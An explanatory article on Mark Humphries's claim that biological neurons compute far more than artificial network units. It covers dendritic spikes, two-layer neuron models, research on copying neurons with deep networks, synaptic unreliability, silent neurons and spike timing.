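# Mark Humphries on how biological neurons differ from the units of artificial neural networks

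## Humphries's claim, and the two things called neurons

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small calculating elements, each passing its result on to others. Such networks underlie ChatGPT and most other current AI. Engineers often call the elements neurons, after the cells that carry signals in the brain, though "unit" is a more neutral word. Mark Humphries, a computational neuroscientist who writes about the brain for general readers, argues that the cell does much more than the unit does.

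Humphries holds the chair in computational neuroscience at the University of Nottingham. According to his profile page at The Transmitter, his lab investigates how groups of neurons jointly represent what has happened, what is happening and what is about to happen, and how animals use this to decide what to do. He took his doctorate at Sheffield and later held fellowships in Paris and Manchester. On his University of Nottingham page, he describes himself as a systems neuroscientist who works with computational and statistical models instead of animals, which in practice means analysing recordings of hundreds or thousands of neurons at once. He told the interviewer in *Neural Networks* (2018) that he came to neuroscience "via coding", after a childhood interest in robots and AI. He is the founding editor of The Spike, a Medium publication started in 2016. In an announcement to fellow neuroscientists,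 he said its readers included people from AI and machine learning. His book *The Spike* (2021) follows the brain's electrical pulses from eye to hand during the 2.1 seconds in which someone sees the last cookie in a box and reaches for it.

The account below draws on the full text of the 2018 interview and of his announcements of the magazine and the book. His argument about neurons comes from his Medium essay "Your Cortex Contains 17 Billion Computers" (2018). The quotations from it come from two other sites that reproduce passages, Neatorama's *Your Cortex Contains 17 Billion Computers* (2018) and Mind Matters' *Brains are not billions of little computers* (2018). The sources for the book are a summary from Princeton University Press, neuroscientist Sean Noah's review in Knowing Neurons' *Book Review*, and the programme notes for a podcast, Brain Inspired's *BI 102 Mark Humphries* (2021).

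Humphries makes the claim most bluntly in the Neatorama passage. He first describes the usual account of a neuron, in which the dendrites, the branches that receive most of its inputs, merely collect signals. Each signal shifts the cell's voltage slightly, and when enough small shifts have added up, the cell sends out a spike, a brief all-or-nothing pulse of voltage. He grants that this is a handy way to think, but then writes, "It forms the basis for all artificial neural networks. It's wrong." He rejects the account because dendrites can produce spikes of their own.

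Humphries's criticism applies to neuroscientists as well as engineers, because the summing neuron was also neuroscience's dominant picture from the 1940s and '50s, according to Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons*. Humphries still uses something like it. In the 2018 interview, he explained memory by describing a childhood scene as a set of connected neurons that are active together, so that a smell which switches on a few of them brings back the rest. This explanation requires only that a neuron can be on or off and can switch on its neighbours.

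### The artificial unit

A unit takes in several numbers and puts out one. Call the inputs x1 to xn. Each has a weight, w, which sets how much that input counts and whether it pushes the total up or down. A further number, the bias b, goes into the total whatever the inputs are. The total then passes through a fixed function f, the activation function, and the result is the unit's output, or activation:

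y = f(w1x1 + w2x2 + ... + wnxn + b)

Suppose a unit receives three inputs of 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, with weights of 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3 and a bias of −0.2. The products of the inputs and weights are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.6, which add up to 1.2, and the bias lowers the total to 1.0. A traditional choice for f is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), which converts any total z into a number between 0 and 1; here it gives 0.73. Another common choice, the rectified linear function, keeps positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so it gives 1.0. The function f must be nonlinear, because layers of units that only added their weighted inputs would be equivalent to a single layer.

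Training changes the weights and biases but not the form of the calculation. What matters for the comparison with the cell is that the output depends only on the total. Inputs of 1.75, 0.5 and 0 also bring the example unit to 1.0, so its output is the same as before. For a given total, it makes no difference which inputs were large, and the formula doesn't include how near inputs are to each other or the order in which they arrive.

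*Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, makes the point with two headings. A slide headed "This is in your brain" shows a drawing of a biological neuron, and the next slide, headed "This is not in your brain", shows a diagram of a unit.

### A signal's path through a real neuron

There is no standard biological neuron to compare with the artificial unit. *The Handbook of Brain Theory and Neural Networks* opens its account with "We introduce the neuron" and immediately warns that "the" is the dangerous word, since the human brain alone contains radically different types of neuron. The description below gives the common pattern, with figures from *Neuronal Dynamics*, a textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues.

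When a spike reaches the end of a neuron's axon, the fibre that carries its outgoing signals, it arrives at a synapse, the junction with the next cell. At the most common type of synapse in vertebrates, a tiny gap separates the two cells. The spike sets off a chain of chemical reactions that releases a neurotransmitter into the gap. Receptors on the far side detect the chemical, channels open in the membrane, and charged particles flow into the receiving cell. The inside of that cell is normally at about −65 millivolts relative to its surroundings. An excitatory synapse briefly makes the voltage less negative, and an inhibitory synapse makes it more negative.

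These small changes spread from the dendrites to the soma, or cell body. A single excitatory input raises the voltage there by about 1 millivolt, and the cell does not send a spike until its voltage is 20 to 30 millivolts above rest. Gerstner and colleagues say this takes 20 to 50 incoming spikes within a short window. That range is consistent with the voltages, since 20 to 30 spikes would be enough if they arrived together, and more are needed when the effects of the early ones have begun to fade before the later ones arrive.

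Once the voltage crosses the threshold, the cell produces its own spike, a pulse of about 100 millivolts that lasts one or two milliseconds. The spike travels down the axon without changing shape and, in vertebrate cortex, often reaches more than 10,000 other neurons. A neuron's spikes all look alike, so their number and timing carry information, not their shape. For a moment after a spike, even a very strong input cannot trigger a second one, and for a while after that a second spike is harder to trigger.

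The textbook writes the voltage before a spike as a sum:

u(t) = u_rest + Σj Σk εj(t − tjk)

Here u_rest is the resting voltage, tjk is the time at which input neuron j sent its k-th spike, and εj is the small rise and fall in voltage that such a spike causes. The formula resembles the unit's, with εj in place of a weight, but each term in the sum depends on how long ago its spike came, and the cell outputs a pulse at a particular moment rather than a number. The sum holds only while few spikes are coming in. Gerstner and colleagues call summing plus a threshold a "first and rough approximation" of how a neuron behaves, and then build their models on it. Humphries calls much the same picture wrong, but he agrees with them that it is useful and incomplete.

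### How the unit came to be called a neuron

The name goes back to a collaboration between Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a mathematician. Their 1943 paper, *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, started from the fact that a neuron either fires or does not. A neuron's firing can then stand for a statement that is true or false, and a network of neurons can be expressed in logic. Abraham notes in *(Physio)logical Circuits* that the paper is often described as a landmark of cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and communication in animals and machines.

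To make this work they assumed the following:

- Firing is all-or-none.
- A neuron fires when a fixed number of its synapses are active together, and neither the position of those synapses nor the neuron's earlier activity alters the number.
- The only delay that matters is the one at the synapse, so the network advances in steps.
- A single active inhibitory synapse prevents firing altogether.
- The structure of the network never changes.

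A neuron in McCulloch and Pitts's model might need two active synapses to fire. If neurons A and B have one synapse each on it, it fires one step after both have fired, which is the logical "A and B". If each has two synapses, either can make it fire, so the result is "A or B". If A has two excitatory synapses and B has an inhibitory one, the result is "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts used such neurons to reproduce a real illusion, in which a cold object touched briefly to the skin feels hot but feels cold if it stays there. In their network, the neuron for "hot" fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. The neuron for "cold" fires only if the cold receptor was active on both of the last two steps.

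McCulloch and Pitts's model leaves out much of the cell. Its synapses join an axon directly to a cell body, so there are no dendrites, and McCulloch and Pitts presented this as accepted neurophysiology. They made other omissions knowingly. In their introduction, they describe impulses arriving at "neighboring synapses" and mention that position has known effects in electrical stimulation, but their formal model ignores position. They also knew that thresholds drift and that learning alters connections. They proved that a fictitious network with fixed parts can match the behaviour of a changing one, but cautioned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They had therefore already conceded part of Humphries's claim that the summing neuron is wrong, but not the part he emphasizes, which concerns dendrites.

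The perceptron introduced learning. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine" in which a layer of sensory points feeds a layer of association units, which drive the responses. He called the association units both "A-units" and "cells", and both vocabularies have been in use ever since. An A-unit adds up its excitatory and inhibitory impulses and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Inhibition is subtracted from the total, as with a negative weight today, whereas in the main 1943 model a single inhibitory impulse could stop a unit from firing. Rosenblatt also gave each A-unit an adjustable "value", the strength of the impulses it sends, which activity or reinforcement could change. This value belongs to the sending unit, not to each connection as in modern networks, although Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*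 describes the perceptron as learning through weights on its connections.

Rosenblatt thought that models in the style of McCulloch and Pitts required wiring and synchronization too exact for any biological system, and that refining them would never account for biological intelligence. He proposed using random wiring and the mathematics of probability instead. He wanted to study the general properties of intelligent systems without the special conditions of particular organisms, so he did not add more detail about the cell, and his A-unit still adds up all its inputs in one place.

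Later units still sum their inputs, but they output a graded number instead of an on-or-off pulse, and a standard unit has no clock and no recovery period. In biological terms, the number is most easily read as a firing rate, the number of spikes per second. Rosenblatt had already mentioned versions of his A-unit whose firing frequency depended on the net input. Few engineers need this interpretation. Jurafsky and Martin (2020) explain in *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* that the word "neural" survives because of the 1943 model, but that modern language processing no longer draws on the early biology.

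### Three claims in one comparison

People who say that artificial neurons are nothing like real ones may mean that the unit is a poor description of the cell, that artificial networks are poor models of brains, or that the simplicity of these units limits AI. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

The claim about description is the one Humphries's words directly support, and it is widely accepted. Tomaso Poggio of MIT, one of the founders of computational neuroscience, told Quanta Magazine that artificial neurons are "caricatures" of biological ones. A cell whose output depended only on a weighted total of its inputs would count against it. *The Neuron That Wanted to Be God*, a commentary on AI from The Algorithmic Bridge, remarks that a network's performance is irrelevant to the claim, since a unit that learns well still does not resemble a neuron.

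An artificial network could be a good model of a whole brain even if its units are crude models of neurons, just as physicists predict the pressure of a gas quite well by treating its molecules as points. Jenelle Feather, then at the Flatiron Institute, told Quanta that today's networks, despite their differences from real brains, are more like parts of them than any earlier models were. In the same article, the historian Matthew Cobb dismissed the 1943 scheme outright. Humphries partly agrees with the critics. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters, he concludes that the cortex is "a neural network of neural networks", which rules out a model with one simple unit for each cell. But he keeps the comparison with computing, arguing that if brains are computers because they are like neural networks, then single neurons must be computers too. In the quoted passages, he does not discuss how well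 an artificial network might predict what a brain does.

The claim about AI's limits concerns performance and can be tested only by measuring performance. Srikanth Ramaswamy, who heads the neural circuits lab at Newcastle University, made a version of it when he told Quanta that more biological detail would do a lot to help artificial networks reason. But several simple units together may do the work of one complicated cell, in which case a bigger network makes up for having simpler units. The statement that Humphries's essay explains why brains are so much more powerful than any AI comes from the blogger at the end of the Neatorama post, not from Humphries. Humphries did discuss the question "Do details matter for AI?" on the Brain Inspired podcast in April 2021, but the programme notes list only the question and a slot of about five minutes, not his answer.

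## Dendrites: a single neuron as a network

Humphries argues that neurons do more than sum their inputs, because their dendrites can make spikes. In the passage that Neatorama reproduces, he writes that when enough inputs arrive together on one small stretch of dendrite, their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. On this view, each stretch transforms its inputs before passing anything on, much like a unit in the first layer of an artificial network, and the cell body acts as the next layer. This is why he describes the cortex as a network of networks. In the passage at Mind Matters, he counts all of the cortex's 17 billion neurons as computers, and "perhaps" all 86 billion in the brain.

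### How a dendrite makes a spike

Much of the extra effect comes from the NMDA receptor, a channel found at many excitatory synapses. Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026), in *Local processors*, explain that it opens only under two conditions. The neurotransmitter glutamate must bind to it, and the voltage nearby must already have risen enough to push out a magnesium ion that plugs the channel at rest. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, use a standard formula for the fraction of channels that are unplugged at a voltage of V millivolts:

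fraction unplugged = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.077V) / 3.57)

This gives about 2 per cent at −65 millivolts, 14 per cent at −40 and 43 per cent at −20. A lone input therefore produces little current through its NMDA receptors. Several inputs close together raise the local voltage, which unplugs more channels. These raise the voltage further, until the dendrite produces a spike.

An NMDA spike lasts 50 to 100 milliseconds and spreads only about 30 micrometres along its branch, according to Hu and colleagues. Dendrites also produce calcium spikes, which start in the long apical dendrite and can make the cell send a burst of ordinary spikes down its axon. Dendritic sodium spikes last only milliseconds and often stay local.

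Humphries's phrase "simultaneous inputs" shouldn't be taken too literally. Li and colleagues simulated human neurons whose synapses had both NMDA receptors and the faster AMPA receptors, which have no magnesium plug. Inputs that arrived at exactly the same instant mostly produced less than their sum, while inputs that arrived at random, about 20 times a second at each synapse, produced clearly more. In these simulations, timing affected the result more than the distance between synapses did.

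### An example with four inputs

Take a neuron with inputs a and b on one branch and c and d on another. An active input counts as 1 and a silent one as 0. Each branch adds its inputs and squares the sum, a crude stand-in for the dendritic boost, and the cell body adds the two results:

total = (a + b)² + (c + d)²

If a and b are active, the total is 2² + 0² = 4, and c and d together also give 4. If a and c are active, or b and d, each branch has one active input and the total is 1² + 1² = 2. With a threshold of 3, the neuron sends a spike for ab and cd but not for ac and bd, although two inputs are active in each case.

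No single threshold unit can do this. Suppose its weights are wa, wb, wc and wd, and it fires when the weighted total exceeds a threshold θ. It would have to satisfy four inequalities:

- wa + wb > θ
- wc + wd > θ
- wa + wc ≤ θ
- wb + wd ≤ θ

Adding the top two inequalities gives wa + wb + wc + wd > 2θ, but adding the bottom two gives wa + wb + wc + wd ≤ 2θ. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights and threshold will work. A graded activation function doesn't help either if its output never falls when the total rises.

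For these patterns, the single neuron with two branches is equivalent to a small network of three ordinary threshold units in two layers. One unit fires if a and b are both active, another fires if c and d are both active, and an output unit fires if either of them fires.

### Evidence from simulated cells and from tissue

The best-known version of the two-layer neuron comes from a simulation by Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), described in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*. They used a compartmental model, which divides a cell into short segments and calculates the voltage in each, to simulate a pyramidal neuron from the CA1 region of the hippocampus. Pyramidal neurons are the main type in the mammalian forebrain. When they activated dozens of synapses at high frequency throughout the cell's apical dendrites, a simple formula predicted its firing rate. The formula treats each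 of several dozen long, thin end branches as a unit that passes its input through an S-shaped curve. At the low end of the curve, each extra input adds more than the last, as with the squaring above, but further up the curve levels off.

The formula covers only the firing rate. Ma, Li and Zhou (2023) point out in *Mapping Biological Neuron Dynamics into an Interpretable Two-layer Artificial Neural Network* that two-layer models of this kind couldn't predict exact spike times.

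Evidence from tissue followed in 2004, when researchers stimulated thin dendrites of rat cortical neurons at two places at once. The combined response to nearby inputs on the same branch followed an S-shaped curve, while inputs on different branches simply added up. This is the most direct support for Humphries's description, but it doesn't show how many units a neuron contains. Hu and colleagues report that neuroscientists still disagree about how finely to divide a dendrite. Proposals range from whole regions of the cell to single spines, the tiny bumps on which many synapses sit.

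In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020), Albert Gidon, Matthew Larkum and colleagues studied neurons from layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex, in tissue outside the body. When they passed current into the dendrites, they recorded brief spikes. The spikes continued when the researchers blocked sodium but stopped when they blocked calcium, Medical Xpress (2020) reports. Calcium spikes in rodent dendrites usually last much longer. Gidon told Quanta Magazine that stronger stimulation also weakened the response.

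Those measurements came from human cells, but the result that attracted most attention, that a single dendrite can compute "exclusive or", comes from a computer model that Poirazi and Athanasia Papoutsi built to reflect the recordings. Exclusive or means responding to either of two inputs but not to both. A threshold unit can't compute this. It must produce no output when neither input is active, so its threshold can't be below zero, and two inputs that each exceed such a threshold alone will also exceed it together. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert offered a proof in 1969 that single-layer networks fail at this task. The proof doesn't apply to the modelled dendrite because its response falls again once the input becomes too strong.

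Poirazi told Quanta that two dendrites together can already compute exclusive or, so she wasn't sure what the brain would gain from neurons with more complicated parts. Larkum cautioned, in remarks carried by ECN Berlin, that nobody yet knew whether these dendrites were unique to humans or how they behave when the whole brain is active. Li and colleagues have since tested the idea in models of three human neurons, using the calcium mechanism from the 2020 work. The effect reached the cell body and survived when they scattered the synapses over several branches, but it broke down when the inputs arrived at the same time. If it occurs in a living brain, it probably depends on inputs that are spread out in time.

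### How large a network one neuron needs

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) quantified the complexity of a neuron by training artificial networks to copy one. They sent random input spikes into a detailed compartmental model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from the rat cortex. An artificial network received the same spikes and had to predict the cell's voltage and, for each millisecond, whether the cell would fire. They cite a 2013 paper by Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin among earlier work on complicated single neurons, so Humphries was researching this question well before his essay.

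They began with an integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron that adds up its inputs, lets their effects fade and fires at a threshold. A single unit could copy it when given the previous 80 milliseconds of input. Copying the layer 5 cell required a network of seven layers with 128 units each. That network accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage and scored 0.991 for predicting spikes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

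Then they removed the simulated cell's NMDA receptors, which let neighbouring inputs reinforce one another. A single layer of 128 units now copied the cell just as well, so the receptors had accounted for most of the depth the network needed. The one-unit network still failed, so some complexity remained. Inputs to the farthest apical branches also became almost useless for predicting the cell's spikes.

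The researchers also modelled one branch of a mouse neuron with nine synapses, and four units were enough to copy it. One of the four responded best when the synapses became active in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body.

ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the Hebrew University's brain research centre, equates one cortical neuron with roughly 600 to 900 point neurons. Seven layers of 128 units make 896, near the top of that range. Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, because their training might have missed a smaller one.

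Ma and colleagues found a much smaller one by using different building blocks. Their two-layer network first works out the voltage vi that each synapse would cause alone. It then adds these voltages together, along with a term for every pair of synapses:

v = Σ vi + Σ ajk vj vk + v0

The number ajk sets how strongly synapses j and k affect each other, and v0 is a constant. For a simulated layer 2/3 neuron with NMDA receptors, this network accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in voltage with about a hundredth as many parameters as the seven-layer design, which accounted for 94 per cent. The seven layers are therefore needed partly because it is hard to build multiplication out of units that only add. The squaring branches in the four-input example also add a term for each pair of inputs. When inputs are 0 or 1, (a + b)² equals a + b + 2ab, which is the sum plus an extra 2 when both inputs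 are 1.

### Human and rat neurons compared

A study that made news in July 2026 applied the copying method to human cells. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, the preprint of the published paper, kept the artificial network fixed at three layers of 128 units and measured how well it could copy 12 human and 12 rat neurons. The shapes of the cells came from reconstructions of real neurons, but the researchers simulated all the electrical activity. They turned the spike-prediction score, A, into an index of complexity:

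index = log10(1000(1 − A)) / 2

A score of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and a score of 0.9 gives an index of 1. Human neurons averaged 0.38 and rat neurons 0.22.

Those averages convert back to scores of about 0.994 for the human cells and 0.997 for the others. The network copied both kinds well, though it fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much for the human cells. In the researchers' results in *FCI neuron TCNs* on Hugging Face, all 24 cells have scores above 0.99.

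The surface area of the dendrites alone accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the index. Synapses also mattered, since human neurons' lead over rat neurons shrank when every cell had rat synapses. Human synapses pass more current than rat ones, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage. Either difference alone raised the index only slightly, but together they raised it a good deal. On one branch of a simulated human neuron, the combined response began to exceed the sum of the separate responses when about 35 synapses were active at once, which is one example of what "enough inputs" can mean in Humphries's account.

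Dolan (2026), in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, contrasts human neurons with those of "other mammals", but the only other species in the study was the rat. The simulated dendrites had no calcium or sodium channels, so the simulations did not include the spikes that Gidon's group discovered. Aizenbud and colleagues suggest a link between complex neurons and human cognition, but their cells received random inputs and performed no task.

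That last limitation also applies to Beniaguev's work. A neuron may be hard to imitate without doing anything useful with its complexity, and needing a seven-layer network to imitate it doesn't mean that it can do whatever such a network can. Beniaguev and colleagues propose testing this more directly by training the simulated neuron on a real task, such as recognizing handwritten digits.

### The reply: use more units

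In Antikythera's *Ourselves*, a chapter of his book on intelligence, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google considers it easy to counter the complaint that real neurons are vastly more complicated than artificial ones. Universal approximation theorems show that a network with enough simple units can approximate any of a very broad class of functions as closely as one likes. He argues that a larger network of simplified neurons can therefore, in principle, approximate a network of complex ones.

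The argument is sound, and the three threshold units that replaced the two-branched neuron are a small example of it. But it also supports Humphries's point about description. If replacing one neuron takes many units, a unit is not equivalent to a neuron, and comparing brains with AI systems by counting neurons against units is misleading. At 900 units per cell, the cortex's 17 billion neurons would correspond to about 15 trillion units. The real figure is probably much lower, since 900 is an upper bound for one large, elaborate type of cell. Gidon told Quanta that other parts of the brain have plenty of smaller neurons that are more like points.

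The theorems guarantee that suitable weights exist, but a network that has them could still be too big to be practical. On a digital computer, though, simple units may well need less computation than detailed neuron models. Beniaguev's seven-layer copy ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation it replaced, according to Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021).

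The theorems also don't guarantee that training will find the right weights. In Beniaguev and colleagues' account, a living neuron can learn only by changing its synapses, which correspond to the input layer of the copy. The cell's structure fixes everything after that. An engineer who replaced the neuron with an ordinary seven-layer network would normally train every layer. Ma and colleagues put the seven-layer network's parameters in the tens of millions, while the layer 5 cell in their own simulations had 1,278 synapses. Two systems that produce the same outputs can still learn very different things from the same examples. Dendrites may also help deliver the error signals that guide learning.

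### Artificial networks with dendrites

Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power* (2026), the press release for the human neuron study, raises the prospect of AI built from units that are themselves "computationally deep". Spyridon Chavlis and Poirazi had already tried a modest version in *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024). They built image classifiers in which each artificial cell body receives signals only from its own set of dendrites.

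Each dendrite in Chavlis and Poirazi's networks has 16 input weights, whereas each first-layer unit in an ordinary fully connected network has 784 when the images are 28 by 28 pixels. In the most efficient version, a dendrite's 16 pixels form a small square patch of the image. The dendrites and cell bodies are all ordinary units, and each cell body receives the outputs of its own dendrites. Chavlis and Poirazi trained these networks by backpropagation, the standard method, and compared them with fully connected networks that had the same number of layers. The table gives the best accuracy that the patch version and the ordinary network reached on five sets of images, and their accuracy on a harder test in which the training images came one category at a time.

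| Task | With dendrites | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Clothing | 90.3% | 89.3% |
| Japanese characters | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| Handwritten letters and digits | 83.2% | 83.4% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 57.0% | 49.1% |
| Clothing, one category at a time | 59.7% | 28.5% |

Accuracy was nearly equal on most tasks, and the main gain was in size. Networks whose dendrites each received only a few pixels matched the accuracy of the best ordinary networks while using 10 to 1,000 times fewer trainable parameters. When the dendrites received the whole image, the networks were still accurate but lost this advantage.

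Part of the saving came from having fewer connections. Chavlis and Poirazi also tested networks with equally restricted inputs but random sparse wiring in place of separate trees of dendrites. These networks came closer to the dendritic ones, but the dendritic networks still did better. Because the artificial dendrites are ordinary units, the experiment supports Agüera y Arcas's view that simple units can suffice. It also gives engineers a reason to care about the anatomy, because grouping those units into branches reduced the number of weights the network had to learn.

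The networks had fewer parameters, but each training step needed extra calculations because existing software repeatedly multiplies the missing connections by zero. The tests also used small images and simple networks. Chavlis and Poirazi propose putting dendritic layers into transformers, the type of network behind current language models, where cutting parameters by this much would matter far more.

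## Spikes, noise, ongoing activity and neuromodulators

Humphries's essay is about what happens inside a neuron, while his book *The Spike* is mostly about what neurons send to one another. It has chapters on failure, "the dark neuron problem" and spontaneity. According to Princeton University Press, Humphries asks in the book why most neurons are silent and why most spikes fail to arrive, and he argues that spontaneous spikes carry out fundamental computations by predicting what will happen. By contrast, whenever a program runs a standard artificial network, every unit produces its number and every connection passes that number on.

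### Spikes that fail at the synapse

A spike that reaches the end of an axon does not always release neurotransmitter. The chemical sits in small packets, and whether a packet opens is partly a matter of chance. If a connection has N release sites and each works with probability p, the chance that nothing crosses is

(1 − p)^N

If a connection has ten release sites, each with a release probability of 0.1, the chance that a spike releases no transmitter at any of them is 0.35. Real connections are about as unreliable. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* cites data from hippocampal and neocortical neurons in which the chance of complete failure is 0.3 to 0.4, even with as many as ten sites. *Synapse Geometry and Receptor Dynamics Modulate Synaptic Strength* gives a release probability of around 0.2 for neurons in the CA1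 region of the hippocampus, so a synapse with one site would fail to release transmitter for about four spikes in five.

How often transmission fails depends heavily on the strength of the connection. Medium and strong connections between pyramidal neurons in the neocortex are very reliable, while the weakest fail up to 100 per cent of the time, according to *Columnar Architecture Improves Noise Robustness in a Model Cortical Network*. A spike often has no effect at a particular synapse, but it goes to thousands of synapses at once, so the publisher's phrase about spikes that never reach "any destination" needs some care. If 10,000 synapses each respond one time in five, about 2,000 of them still pass the signal on.

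A synapse's failures to release neurotransmitter could save energy and materials, as *Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off* suggests. They also give the receiving neuron's receptors time to recover, since they become temporarily insensitive after responding. *Synapse Geometry* estimates that, at 20 spikes a second, a synapse with a release probability of 0.2 produces about three times as much current as one that releases every time.

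A unit's weight can represent the average effect of an unreliable synapse. *Unveiling the Synaptic Function and Structure Using Paired Recordings* reports that one excitatory input in the neocortex typically shifts the receiving cell's voltage by about 0.5 millivolts, though a few inputs shift it by more than 2 millivolts. If a synapse produced a 0.5-millivolt shift one time in five, a weight could represent its average effect of 0.1 millivolts, but not the variation around that average. Engineers sometimes add such variation during training by switching off random units, a technique called dropout, but they normally leave every unit on when the network is in use.

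### Dark neurons

For decades neuroscientists overestimated how busy the cortex is, because their electrodes detected only cells that sent spikes. In Nautilus' *Here's Why Your Brain Seems Mostly Dormant* (2015), neuroscientist Kelly Clancy describes how the engineer David Robinson pointed out in 1968 that an electrode lowered into the brain should pick up about 200 cells, yet researchers were lucky to find five. Later recordings from inside neurons showed that the familiar rates of 10 to 100 spikes a second apply only to the most active 3 to 20 per cent of neurons.

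The brain's energy supply also suggests that neurons spike rarely. Spikes use a lot of energy, and Clancy reports that the human brain's glucose consumption can support less than one spike per neuron per second on average. Neurocritic, in *Overview of 'The Spike'*, quotes an estimate from Humphries's book of 34 billion billion cortical spikes in a lifetime. Divided among 17 billion cortical neurons over 80 years, that is about 0.8 spikes per neuron per second, which fits Clancy's figure well.

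A dark neuron still receives inputs, and its voltage rises and falls, but it seldom reaches the threshold. One explanation is sparse coding, in which each neuron responds only to something specific, so a few active cells represent any given sight or sound. Dark neurons may also be a reserve for learning. When researchers trimmed a mouse's whisker, the less active neurons were the ones that became more sensitive to the remaining whiskers. Rodent experiments reported by NYU Langone suggest that some of the cells least active during a task may be the most important for doing it correctly.

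It is less certain how many neurons are truly silent. Fewer than 10 per cent of neurons in a rat's primary auditory cortex fire in response to sounds, but Discover's *Silent Neurons* questions the claim that most of the brain's neurons never fire. A neuron that doesn't respond to any sound in an experiment might respond to a sound that wasn't tested.

Artificial units can be silent too. A rectified linear unit outputs zero whenever its total is negative. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained an artificial network on images while limiting how many units could be active at once, and its units came to respond to local edges, much as neurons in the visual cortex do. The bigger difference is that a silent neuron saves the energy of a spike, whereas an ordinary computer usually does the same multiplication whether the activation is zero or not.

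### Can an activation stand for a firing rate?

A common reply is that a unit's activation is meant to represent a firing rate rather than individual spikes, and that the noise averages out. Whether this averaging works depends on how long the receiving neuron can collect input and how many neurons it receives input from.

Take a neuron that fires at random, 10 times a second on average. In 100 milliseconds it sends one spike on average, but the number varies a lot. If m is the average, the probability of exactly k spikes is

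P(k) = e^(−m) m^k / k!

With m = 1, the neuron sends no spikes 37 per cent of the time, one spike 37 per cent of the time, and two or more 26 per cent of the time. A cell that has to react within 100 milliseconds can't learn the rate from this one input. Over 10 seconds it would receive about 100 spikes, give or take 10, but that is too long to wait to get the cookie.

It can do better by adding up many inputs at once. The average over 100 such neurons varies by only about 10 per cent, provided that they fire independently. Real neurons often don't. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, notes that neuroscientists have long known their activity to be correlated. For n neurons in which every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variation of the average in this example is

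√(1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n)

A correlation of only 0.1 between neurons raises the variation for 100 neurons from 10 to 33 per cent, and adding more neurons cannot bring it below 32 per cent. Low firing rates also increase the variation. At one spike a second instead of ten, it takes 1,000 independent neurons to reduce it to 10 per cent.

In The Transmitter's *Averaging is a convenient fiction of neuroscience*, Humphries objects that researchers usually average a neuron's response over many repeats of an event, while the neurons receiving its spikes get only the current response. His main example is an experiment in which monkeys judged whether most of the dots on a screen were moving left or right. Averaged over trials and cells, activity in part of the cortex ramped up steadily, as if the neurons were accumulating evidence. On single trials, many neurons did something else, and some seemed to jump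 suddenly to a higher rate. If 100 neurons each jump from 5 to 25 spikes a second at different moments, their average climbs smoothly although none of them does. Humphries concedes that the combined signal may be all the rest of the brain needs, but he objects that nobody knows whether it is.

Humphries has also relied on averaging in his own work. Humphries, Khamassi and Gurney (2012), in *Dopaminergic control of the exploration-exploitation trade-off via the basal ganglia*, built a model from units much like those in an artificial network, each representing the average activity of a group of neurons. Interpreting a unit's activation this way is more defensible than treating it as the firing rate of one cell, at least when the group is large, its neurons respond alike, and their inputs change slowly.

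### When timing matters

Averaging discards information when the exact moment of a spike matters. Humphries's 2020 paper cites neurons that carry signals from whiskers. When a whisker makes the same movement again, these neurons can repeat their spikes to within tens of microseconds. Owls use delays on that scale to locate sounds. In insects and songbirds, shifting a motor neuron's spikes by a few milliseconds can change the movement. Spike timing in the cortex is less precise, on the order of tens of milliseconds.

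Rate codes and timing codes are not sharply distinct, because both depend on how finely one divides time. Humphries observes that long time-steps imply a rate code and short ones a timing code. In a one-millisecond step, a neuron can hardly send more than one spike, so its activation becomes a 0 or a 1.

Spiking neural networks work this way. Many use simple integrate-and-fire neurons, which Beniaguev's group could copy with a single unit. In *A Practical Guide to Tuning Spiking Neuronal Dynamics*, Gebhardt, Ororbia and colleagues (2026) explain how to feed these networks ordinary data. One method treats a pixel's brightness as the probability of a spike at each time step, so a pixel with a brightness of 0.3 sends a spike on about 30 of every 100 steps. Spiking networks add spikes and time to the artificial neuron, but usually not working dendrites.

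### Activity with no input

Outside stimuli do not seem to cause most of the brain's activity, according to the notes to Brain Science's *Understanding Action Potentials (spikes) with Mark Humphries*. Some neurons fire without being driven by others, and loops of connections can keep activity going after its original cause is gone.

This activity has structure. In a study that Humphries discusses in the 2020 paper, Stringer and colleagues recorded about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice for an hour or more while the animals moved spontaneously. They found 128 patterns of shared activity that accounted for about 86 per cent of the variation. The strongest patterns changed slowly, over tens of seconds.

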